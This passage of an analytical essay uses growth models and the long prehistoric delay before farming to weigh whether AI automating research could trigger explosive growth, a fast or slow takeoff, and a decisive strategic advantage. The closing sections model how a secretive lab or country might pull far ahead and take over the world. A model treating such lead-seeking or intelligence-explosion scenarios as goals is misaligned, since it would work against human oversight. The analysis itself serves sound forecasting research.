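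The increase in rewards before 5000 BC looks much more like the arrival of a better climate and farming than a change in property rights. The twentieth-century increase is more believable, since many countries began to pay large numbers of researchers.

Jones's explanation fits within the feedback account. When he kept rewards constant, the model still produced thousands of years of very slow growth followed by a takeoff at about the right time, although it made the population too large. Without the twentieth-century rise in rewards, rapid growth in living standards would have come more than 300 years later. Institutions thus affected the date of the takeoff but were not needed for it to happen. The simulation also starts after about 95% of the long delay had passed, with technology set at a level where the population was not growing, so it cannot explain why people had made so little progress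 by then.

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil explain industrialization with a threshold that growth eventually reaches. In their model, a larger population speeds up technological progress until education becomes so valuable that parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Jones notes that this makes something like an industrial revolution inevitable from the beginning. The theory builds on the feedback between population and technology, but the threshold comes long after the first farms, so the theory does little to explain why people took so long to start farming.

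### Telling slow growth from waiting

The most direct test would compare the same region at two dates with similar climates. If more people lived there at the later date, they must have found better ways of getting food. Dow and Reed rely on regional studies of this general kind, from western Europe to Tasmania. These studies mostly find that populations stayed level or changed with the climate.

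Such studies cannot yet rule out slow growth. By Kremer's figures, the world's population rose by only 20% between 25,000 and 10,000 BC, and counts of old campsites and hearths are far too imprecise to show a change that small. Comparing the early Holocene with the previous warm period would be more informative, because Kremer's figures imply an increase of about 80% between 120,000 and 10,000 BC, though part of it came from people settling new continents. If African regions with the same rainfall were no more densely settled at the later date, the case for slow, continuous growth would be much weaker.

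Evidence of farming or intensive plant gathering from that earlier warm period would instead show that people then were capable of it, and that a good climate alone did not start a lasting acceleration. The sea flooded about 8 million square kilometres of land between 10,000 and 5000 BC and may cover some early farms. But Mishra and Tol estimate that this flooding removed only about 5% of the land suited to the earliest farming methods, so it probably hides little of the early Holocene record.

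Toolkits are another way to test these explanations. If knowledge built up slowly throughout the delay, later people should usually have kept what earlier people knew and added to it. If people were stuck in a trap, inventions should have appeared, vanished and reappeared with no lasting gain. The African toolkits that lasted for thousands of years and then disappeared look more like the second pattern, although people may also have dropped a tool because the animals they hunted with it had moved away.

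## Why the acceleration stopped, and whether AI could restart it

Von Foerster's curve predicted an infinite world population on Friday, 13 November 2026, when a little over 8 billion people were alive. The curve, published in 1960, had matched world population well for decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections only began to go wrong around 1993. By the middle of 2023, the formula gave about 54 billion people, compared with 8.06 billion in the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses.

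Growth stopped accelerating long before the population fell below the hyperbolic curve. In the mid-1960s the curve implied growth of 1.6% a year, but the population was growing by about 2%, which carried it above the curve until the 1990s. Yakovenko replaces the curve's infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline that mirrors the rise. That forecast deserves little weight, because the formula leaves out people's decisions about having children. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a United Nations projection of around 11 billion people in 2100.

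### More output, but not more people

The feedback account depends on extra output leading to extra people. Davidson says this link ended in developed countries in about 1880, when birth rates began to fall although incomes were still rising. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. It usually starts when better medicine, sanitation and food supplies lower death rates. Births stay high for a while, so the population grows unusually fast, and then parents start to have fewer children. Much of the world was in the fast middle stage in 1960, which is why the curve looked so alarming. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families.

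Kremer's theory allows for the slowdown. His basic equations assume that population always catches up with technology, and by his constant, 8 billion people should be growing by 4.2% a year and doubling in less than 17 years. But people can reproduce only so fast, while the pace of invention in the model keeps rising, so technology eventually outgrows population and incomes rise for good. If richer parents have fewer children, population growth then falls even though technology is advancing faster than ever. The theory therefore predicts that the hyperbola will end, but only by adding an assumption about family size that comes from observing modern countries, not from the feedback between people and ideas.

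Since the transition, growth in output has mainly made people richer and better educated. Income per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no lasting acceleration. The number of researchers kept rising because countries trained a larger share of their people for research, but that share cannot rise forever. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Davidson therefore thinks that, without a big advance in AI, economic growth is more likely to slow this century than to continue at its present rate.

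### Harder ideas

Besides a shortage of people, growth may also have stopped accelerating because research became less productive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose estimate of φ is −2.1, found that American research effort had to keep growing just to hold productivity growth steady. Thorstad reports their finding that the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014 only because companies increased their research effort to about 18 times its earlier level.

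Thorstad gives similar examples from other researchers. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

AI systems that can do research might restart the acceleration if it stopped because output no longer produced more researchers. But if it stopped because ideas had become too hard to find, adding more researchers, whether human or AI, might not be enough.

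Davidson favours the demographic explanation. He argues that if population had continued to respond to output, growth in the models would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, even with diminishing returns as steep as Bloom's. He also argues that growth in the same models would have stopped accelerating after the demographic transition even if ideas had been much easier to find. The second claim is convincing, but the first fails if land's share of output is above about a third, as it may have been in medieval England. Land matters much less in a modern economy, so Davidson is probably right about the twentieth century, but the margin is too small to settle the matter.

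### How AI could replace the missing people

Davidson illustrates the proposed restart with an extreme case. Suppose a company announces robots that can do any job a person can do, at a lower cost. People could then invest output in building more robots, and the supply of labour would grow with output again:

more ideas → more output → more AI systems → more ideas

This is the old feedback loop with AI systems in place of people. It could also run faster, because a new human researcher needs more than twenty years of care and schooling, while a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

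In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, defining explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one third that it would then cause such growth. His own best guess was about 30%. Economists in the most detailed survey he could find expected much slower growth. On average, they forecast that income per head would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them were at least 90% confident that this rate would stay below 5%. The survey gave them growth rates since 1900 but did not mention earlier acceleration or advanced AI, so their answers are little evidence of what they would expect if machines could replace workers.

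A common objection is that no large economy has ever grown by 30% a year. Even China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than about 10%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before, since the world economy's growth rates of 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were both outside the earlier range. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out explosive growth completely, but it does not show that such growth is likely.

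Davidson also avoids relying on an extension of the old curve. Fits such as Roodman's, which has a median singularity date of 2047, imply that the world economy should already have been growing by about 7% a year, but it had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades. When Davidson started a similar model from the actual rate, explosive growth came about 40 years later.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They were least sure about how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical production would limit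 growth.

Long-run population data give some support to the claim that growth accelerates when output can produce more inventors, though the ancient figures are weak. The case for a restart also requires that AI can replace researchers and that it improves fast enough to keep the feedback going. The population data provide no evidence for either claim, so both depend on measurements of AI systems, nearly all of them from the past few years.

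### The simplest condition

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists derive a condition for acceleration from Jones's rule for invention:

new technology per year = *g* × *p*^ψ × *A*^φ

In this version, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Write *C* for the computing power available for research. If AI systems do all the research, the effective number of researchers is

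*p* = *C* × *A*

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's rule and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *C*^ψ × *A*^(ψ − (1−φ))

Suppose that *C* stays fixed, so that nobody builds more computers. Growth then accelerates if the exponent of *A* is above zero, which means that

ψ / (1−φ) > 1

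This ratio, the return to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If it is greater than one, each doubling of efficiency gives the AI systems enough extra research capacity to achieve the next doubling in less time.

If ψ is 1 and φ is 1/3, the return is 1.5, which is above 1, and the growth rate rises by 26% each time efficiency doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in 4.4 years, and the formula makes it infinite after 4.8 years.

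With a ψ of 1 and a φ of −1, the return is only 0.5, and the growth rate halves with each doubling. The doublings take one year, then two, then four, so a thousandfold improvement takes about a thousand years. The effective number of AI researchers keeps growing, but the difficulty of finding the next idea grows faster.

### A harder test than the one humans passed

The same ratio determines whether growth accelerates in Kremer's model, but there it only has to exceed land's share of output. With a land share of one third, doubling technology allows eight times as many people to live, while doubling software efficiency only doubles the effective number of AI researchers. The ratio therefore has to exceed 1, rather than one third, for software progress to accelerate.

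Past acceleration is therefore weak evidence that AI software would accelerate by itself. At that land share, a return of 0.6 would have been enough to make growth accelerate in human history, but it would not be enough to make the software feedback accelerate. Bloom's figure for the whole American economy gives a return of 0.32, which is far too low, while Jones's preferred φ of 0.5 gives a return of 2, which would be enough.

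The threshold falls again if people or AI systems use the extra output to build more computers, robots and power stations. The calculation then looks like Kremer's, with machines in place of people, and the return has to exceed only the share of output due to resources nobody can make more of, such as land and minerals. If that share is 0.1, even Bloom's figure is high enough. But this wider feedback is slower than feedback through software alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

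Ord adds that even a return above 1 need not lead to a singularity. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems have to design, train and test each new version before it can contribute. If each round always takes three months, AI can improve enormously in a few years, but its ability will be finite at every date. A singularity would require the length of the rounds to shrink toward zero. He also shows that a slightly different equation, in which progress is proportional to *A* × log *A*, accelerates forever without reaching infinity, much as Lee's population model does.

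Ord's other caution is that the equation may instead understate what automated research could do. It describes a growing number of workers of the same ability, but real developers would also try to make the systems more intelligent.

### Tasks that stay slow

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied what happens if machines can do most tasks but not all. In their model, the tasks that remain hard to improve limit how fast the whole economy can grow, which economists call a Baumol effect. Davidson explains that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading to new tasks.

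If every task is essential, the tasks that cannot be sped up limit the overall speedup. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the steps can be sped up and the rest cannot. However fast those nine tenths become, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same idea to AI research. If AI labour became unlimited, research could still rise only to

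highest possible research output = *L* × (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ))

where *L* is the research that the human staff could do alone, *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. With a σ of 0, nothing can replace a missing task, and an *h* of 10% limits research to ten times its original level. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the same *h* allows about 370 times. A few stubborn tasks may therefore leave room for a great deal of progress before they stop it.

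The limit also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Tadepalli concludes that research can keep accelerating even if AI never does every task, as long as the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough and AI's efficiency at the tasks it already does rises fast enough. People eventually become the bottleneck if AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn new tasks. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the effective number of researchers does not grow. In this respect, greater efficiency plays the role of population growth in Kremer's model.

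Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the human-only share indirectly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half of the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power. By these estimates, the human-only share shrinks more than three times as fast as it needs to.

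That margin is less secure than it looks, because the calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that real research has the same mix of task lengths as 96 test tasks. Some important research decisions, such as dropping a project that will never work, take little time but could remain difficult for AI after it has mastered much longer programming tasks.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

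Thorstad, a philosopher, is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times as great as ours. He cites the failure of von Foerster's curve as one warning against projecting rapid growth into the future. Besides bottlenecks, he gives four reasons for doubt.

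He argues that ideas will become harder to find for machines as well as for people, just as a pond runs short of easily caught fish no matter who is fishing. He is right, but this doesn't rule out acceleration, because the condition for acceleration already accounts for the growing difficulty. What matters is how fast the difficulty grows, as his own example of computer chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings and research effort about four, so the return to effort was roughly 5. If better chips had directly supplied the researchers who designed the next ones, that return would have been far above the threshold, even though each improvement took more work than the last.

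His next reason is physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, new factories cost billions of dollars, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them. Ord accepts that every process of this kind must end somewhere, but answers that hyperbolic growth could still describe progress well over a very large range of ability before the limit takes effect. The formula for human population, for example, failed only after the number of people had grown more than a thousandfold since 10,000 BCE. Physical limits are a strong argument against infinite growth, but a much weaker one against a thousandfold improvement in software, unless the limits are close.

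Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields. Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. Thorstad wrote that nobody had yet supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. METR's time horizon, which came later, is a reasonable candidate. But more than half of its recent growth came from additional computing power, which an acceleration driven by software alone would not have.

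Thorstad's most general point is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This applies fully to the claim that machines will soon be as far above people as people are above mice, but less to the narrower claim that AI could raise the growth rate again, because growth rates have risen greatly before. He distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth serious study.

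He is right that a few favourable years cannot establish that growth will last. The return to research may be above 1 now but drop below 1 once researchers have used up the easier improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. For example, if software already runs at half its best possible speed, AI can double that speed once and then has to look for gains elsewhere.

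### Measuring the return to research

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of the return. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have risen about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates from other fields of software. The table's last column shows how long a thousandfold improvement would take at each central estimate, assuming that AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, ψ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. With a return of exactly 1, the improvement would take ten years.

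| Evidence | Central estimate of the return | Range | Years to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. A return just above 1 would also make little difference for years. At 1.07, a thousandfold improvement takes 8.2 years instead of 10, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

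The estimates may be too high because several count only researchers as effort. AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If total research effort grew that fast, the same gain in efficiency would imply a return of only 0.77. The rate of efficiency improvement is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With effort measured by staff alone, those two rates would imply returns of about 0.5 and 2.7.

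Tadepalli drew each uncertain number at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both of his conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges come from past research and leave out some possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of computing power for experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, none met both conditions, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency gains would therefore do the most to settle the question.

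Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that the feedback has about three fifths of the strength needed for AI progress to accelerate without more people or computers, though it seems to be getting stronger. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to accelerate in this way. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

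These two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues measure a feedback in which people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli calculates what would happen as AI took over more and more tasks. Both rely on limited public data. The 9% is a rough estimate, and leading laboratories publish little about how they divide their research spending or how quickly their software improves.

### Signs in the wider economy

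If growth were about to accelerate again, national statistics might show early signs. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven signs that an economy was approaching explosive growth and looked for them in American data up to 2014. Davidson reports that five were absent and the other two were changing so slowly that they suggested explosive growth around 2100. He thought this made it unlikely before about 2040, but he also noted that a new technology can take decades to show up in national statistics.

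An acceleration in AI research might not show up in these figures at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI may advance fastest in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly where success is harder to measure. The feedback could then become self-sustaining inside a few laboratories while the wider economy grew at close to its usual rate.

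## What the delay says about a sudden or gradual AI takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether that would take days or decades, and both sides cite human prehistory. Some point to the hundreds of thousands of years in which people with large brains achieved little, and conclude that intelligence alone is weak. Others point out that one kind of ape took over the planet after a small change in its brain, and expect AI to make a similar jump.

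### Large brains and little power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a careful version of the first view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people today are far more powerful than their prehistoric ancestors because of accumulated tools and knowledge, not biology.

The feedback account fits the same history but suggests a different forecast, because a small population and little inherited knowledge would no longer hold progress back. AI systems start with much of what people have ever written down, and a company can run many fast copies of them, so they would begin near the steep end of the growth curve.

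A rough calculation shows that how quickly AI systems could match the thinking done during the delay depends heavily on what counts as thinking. By Kremer's figures, people lived about 588 billion person-years between 300,000 and 10,000 BC. If a company ran 10 million AI systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, they would do a billion person-years of thinking a year and take 588 years to match that total. But foragers spent most of their time on things other than looking for new methods. If they spent one hour in a thousand trying out new methods, and only those hours count, the AI systems would catch up in about seven months. If only 0.003% of people were looking for new ideas throughout, the share in Jones's model for 25,000 BC, it would take about a week.

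The reply also holds only if written knowledge is enough to work with. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. AI might have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each organisation.

Another assumption is that a shortage of thinking holds progress back. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy.

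Finally, many copies of one system may all have the same ideas. If this duplication lowered ψ in Jones's rule for invention to 0.5, a million times as many minds would produce only a thousand times as much new technology. Copies of a single AI system might soon settle on one solution, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

The feedback account may be wrong about prehistory. If an ice-age climate ruled out farming, the delay would be an example of intelligence failing to overcome an outside obstacle, which would give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel also suspects, based on his reading about the history of agriculture, that the feedback model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. If he is right, more minds would have sped up prehistoric growth less than the model implies.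 Explaining the delay by a lack of people and knowledge doesn't show that AI will be powerful, though the delay is still poor evidence that AI will be weak.

### A small change in the brain

Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of human ones, yet they have nothing resembling human technology. If evolution produced such a large difference with fairly small changes, AI developers might too. A modest improvement could then turn a system of little use into one that outperforms everyone.

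Christiano argued against this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution, he wrote, selected individuals for their number of surviving offspring, not for their skill with technology, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation. When evolution optimises one trait, others can change very suddenly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as possible. If some general reasoning ability is very valuable, they will build a crude version as early as they can and then improve it. So before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already transforming the world. Christiano expects change to be continuous but very fast.

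Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He objects most strongly to the inference that slightly worse technology has slightly smaller effects. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that people have, but less than 10% of the impact. His argument does not depend on why evolution took the route it did. Natural selection added only a few genes, and brains it had shaped for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear reactors. He concludes that some small changes bring very general abilities, and that AI developers could come across one.

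He also argues that feedback can make a tiny difference decisive. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its original value after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the number rises about 22,000-fold. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself might therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it.

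In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had already assessed Christiano's argument, which he thought depended on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at building up a culture, and evolution missed them because it was selecting for something else. Ngo gave this a 50% chance. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He gave this a 30% chance, noting as a counterexample that the field of AI dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book about them. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff, because he was unsure that these questions captured the real disagreement.

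One reason for his doubt about chimpanzees is that culture may be nearly useless until copying becomes reliable. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 learners on average. At 95%, it lasts for about 20. A small improvement in the brain could thus greatly increase how much knowledge a group keeps.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that because evolution moves in small steps, a rapid gain in ability suggests that some small steps bring large gains. This is weak evidence for sudden jumps in AI. A commenter replies that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence only recently, in which case we can infer little about AI from evolution's speed.

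The long delay complicates Yudkowsky's example. People had braincases of modern size about 300,000 years ago but did not start farming until about 12,000 years ago. Whatever changed in the brain gave people power only by letting them build up knowledge, which took thousands of generations. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this is still fast by evolutionary standards, and that AI would not have to wait for anyone to invent farming and writing. The human case therefore fits a sudden gain in ability followed by a long, gradual gain in power. It is good evidence that such thresholds exist, but poor evidence of how quickly crossing one changes the world.

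AI may also have passed this threshold already. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes the argument that AI training will produce something that learns far faster than the training itself, as evolution produced people who learned far faster than evolution could change them. Most of what foragers learned was lost when they died unless somebody had copied it, so human abilities surged once knowledge could accumulate. Developers already train AI systems on that accumulated knowledge, so giving systems access to it cannot produce the same surge again.

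### The number of minds and their quality

Growth models cannot settle this dispute because they count people without measuring each person's ability. In Kremer's model, ten million people produce the same growth in technology as a million people who are each ten times as productive at research. The hypothesis that Garfinkel tests in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* relates growth only to total output, so it has no term for individual ability either.

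If people became more inventive as their numbers grew, population data would reflect both changes. Collins's model, in which inventiveness evolves, also produces accelerating population growth. A model's good fit to history therefore cannot show whether an AI twice as able as a person would contribute as much to innovation as two people or a thousand.

Chimpanzees suggest that below some level of ability, extra minds add almost nothing. Suppose that on average only 200,000 chimpanzees were alive over the past 3 million years. Together they would have lived 600 billion years, about as many as people lived during the whole delay, yet they still use tools as simple as stones for cracking nuts.

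That does not show how much difference ability above the human level would make. A forecast that treats AI systems as additional researchers of ordinary ability could be much too low if they become more able than any person, or much too high if they lack some skill that adding more copies can't replace.

### Gradual growth with little time left

Continuous growth can be extremely fast near the end of the curve, even though the long delay makes it look slow. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double over the past two thousand years. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40. He then illustrates how the acceleration might resume, with doublings that take 10 years, 5 years, 2 years, 1 year and 6 months. Output would grow 32-fold in 18.5 years without any break in the curve, and the first doubling would take more than half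 of that time.

*Takeoff Speeds* calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The strict hyperbola meets this definition. Each doubling takes half the time left before output becomes infinite, so the four-year doubling starts when eight years remain and ends when four remain. The one-year doubling starts when two years remain. Governments that waited until the four-year doubling ended to be sure that growth was accelerating would have two years to prepare before the one-year doubling began.

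A slow takeoff in this sense would therefore be very fast by ordinary standards. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's forecast of such a takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. AI progress so far has also been smooth and fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, as in Tadepalli's data, it grows about sevenfold a year, which would take a system from tasks that take a skilled person an hour to tasks that take most of a working day.

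National statistics might give even less warning. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part is 1% of world output and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output then grows by 5% in the first year, 9% in the second, 19% in the third, 42% in the fourth and 86% in the fifth, even though each part grows at a constant rate.

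Yudkowsky expects still less warning. He thinks regulation and slow institutions would keep early systems from affecting most of the economy, so output would stay on its usual trend until a far more powerful AI suddenly ended that trend. If he is right, a steady economy would not be evidence that AI was progressing slowly. He may be too confident that rules would hold back every profitable use, but the delay is not evidence against him here, since prehistoric people had no such institutions.

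### A 10% lead

Hyperbolic growth also raises the possibility that whoever is slightly ahead ends up far ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the strict hyperbola to ask whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to take over the world. For a group with no outside contact, the formula is

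size after *t* years = *Y* / (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*)

where *Y* is the starting size and *k* is the growth constant. Take two isolated groups with the same constant, one starting at 1 and the other at 1.1. If the larger one initially grows by 1% a year, it reaches its singularity after 100 years.

| Year | Larger group | Smaller group | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
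| 90 | 11 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 99 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| 99.9 | 1,100 | 10.9 | 101 |
| 100 | no finite value | 11 | no finite value |

When the larger group reaches its singularity, the smaller one has grown only 11-fold. The lead hardly seems to matter for most of the century, and then it becomes overwhelming. Under exponential growth, the larger group would have stayed 10% ahead.

Yet the smaller group reaches every point on the larger group's path, including the singularity, exactly ten years later. This ten-year lead in time is a 10% lead in size at the start and an enormous one at the end. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that a leading AI project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff, found that he had confused these two kinds of lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that if all projects keep their ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas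 grows, but its lead in time stays the same.

How much a lead in size widens depends on the scale effect *B*. With Roodman's *B* of 0.55 instead of 1, the smaller group would have grown about 220-fold by the time the larger one reached its singularity. The smaller group would still lose, but only after both had grown much more than with a *B* of 1. If *B* were zero or negative, the lead would not widen at all.

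### Sharing ideas

The calculation assumes that the two groups are completely isolated, as the Old World and Australia nearly were after the seas rose. Suppose instead that both groups can immediately use all of each other's ideas, so that each one's growth rate depends on their combined size. They then grow at the same rate, so they stay 10% apart and reach the singularity together after about 52 years. The time lead shrinks from nearly five years at the start to about six months once both have grown tenfold.

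Even incomplete sharing of ideas prevents most of the widening of a lead. If each group can use all of its own ideas and 90% of the other's, a 10% lead widens to only about 15% while the smaller group grows a thousandfold. Kokotajlo concluded that a leader who made only a small part of the world's discoveries would find it very hard to keep a lead of several years as progress sped up.

This assumes that ideas spread instantly. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* pointed out that spying, leaks and ordinary copying happen at a human pace, which would not speed up because AI research did. Suppose a follower takes a year to copy whatever the leader does. The follower is about 2% behind if output doubles every 30 years, but if it doubles every month, the follower is 12 doublings behind, which makes the leader about 4,000 times as large. The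 Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans did, a gap that was manageable in the 1940s but would be vast if output doubled every month.

AI developers have so far been much closer to the sharing case. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1 also made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question. Competitors can also train their models on the output of any system whose owner sells access.

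Trade also makes it harder for a single leader to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world traded freely but excluded it, their bloc would be three times as large, and on the strict hyperbola the United States would grow by only half before the bloc reached its singularity. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined in this way. Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise the American share to about 70%, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, but it doubts that the country would stay united enough to stop its companies from selling new technology abroad. Britain tried and failed to keep its early machinery from going abroad.

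A single company faces a greater obstacle, because it also needs factories, power stations and robots. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else.

The case for isolation is strongest for software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software alone could plausibly speed up AI progress. A laboratory could keep such improvements to itself more easily than a country could hide a new kind of factory. If AI systems did the research, fewer employees would know enough to take the ideas elsewhere. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models a leader and a follower and finds that the gap between them grows without limit if better AI speeds up AI progress. It adds that a follower who copies the leader's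 software may still lack the computers to run it widely.

Kokotajlo guesses that having about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would be enough for one company to gain a decisive advantage. A developer that stopped publishing, kept its best systems for its own use and automated most of its research would move from the sharing case towards the isolated one. A lead of a few months could then decide the outcome if progress became fast enough for several doublings in that time.
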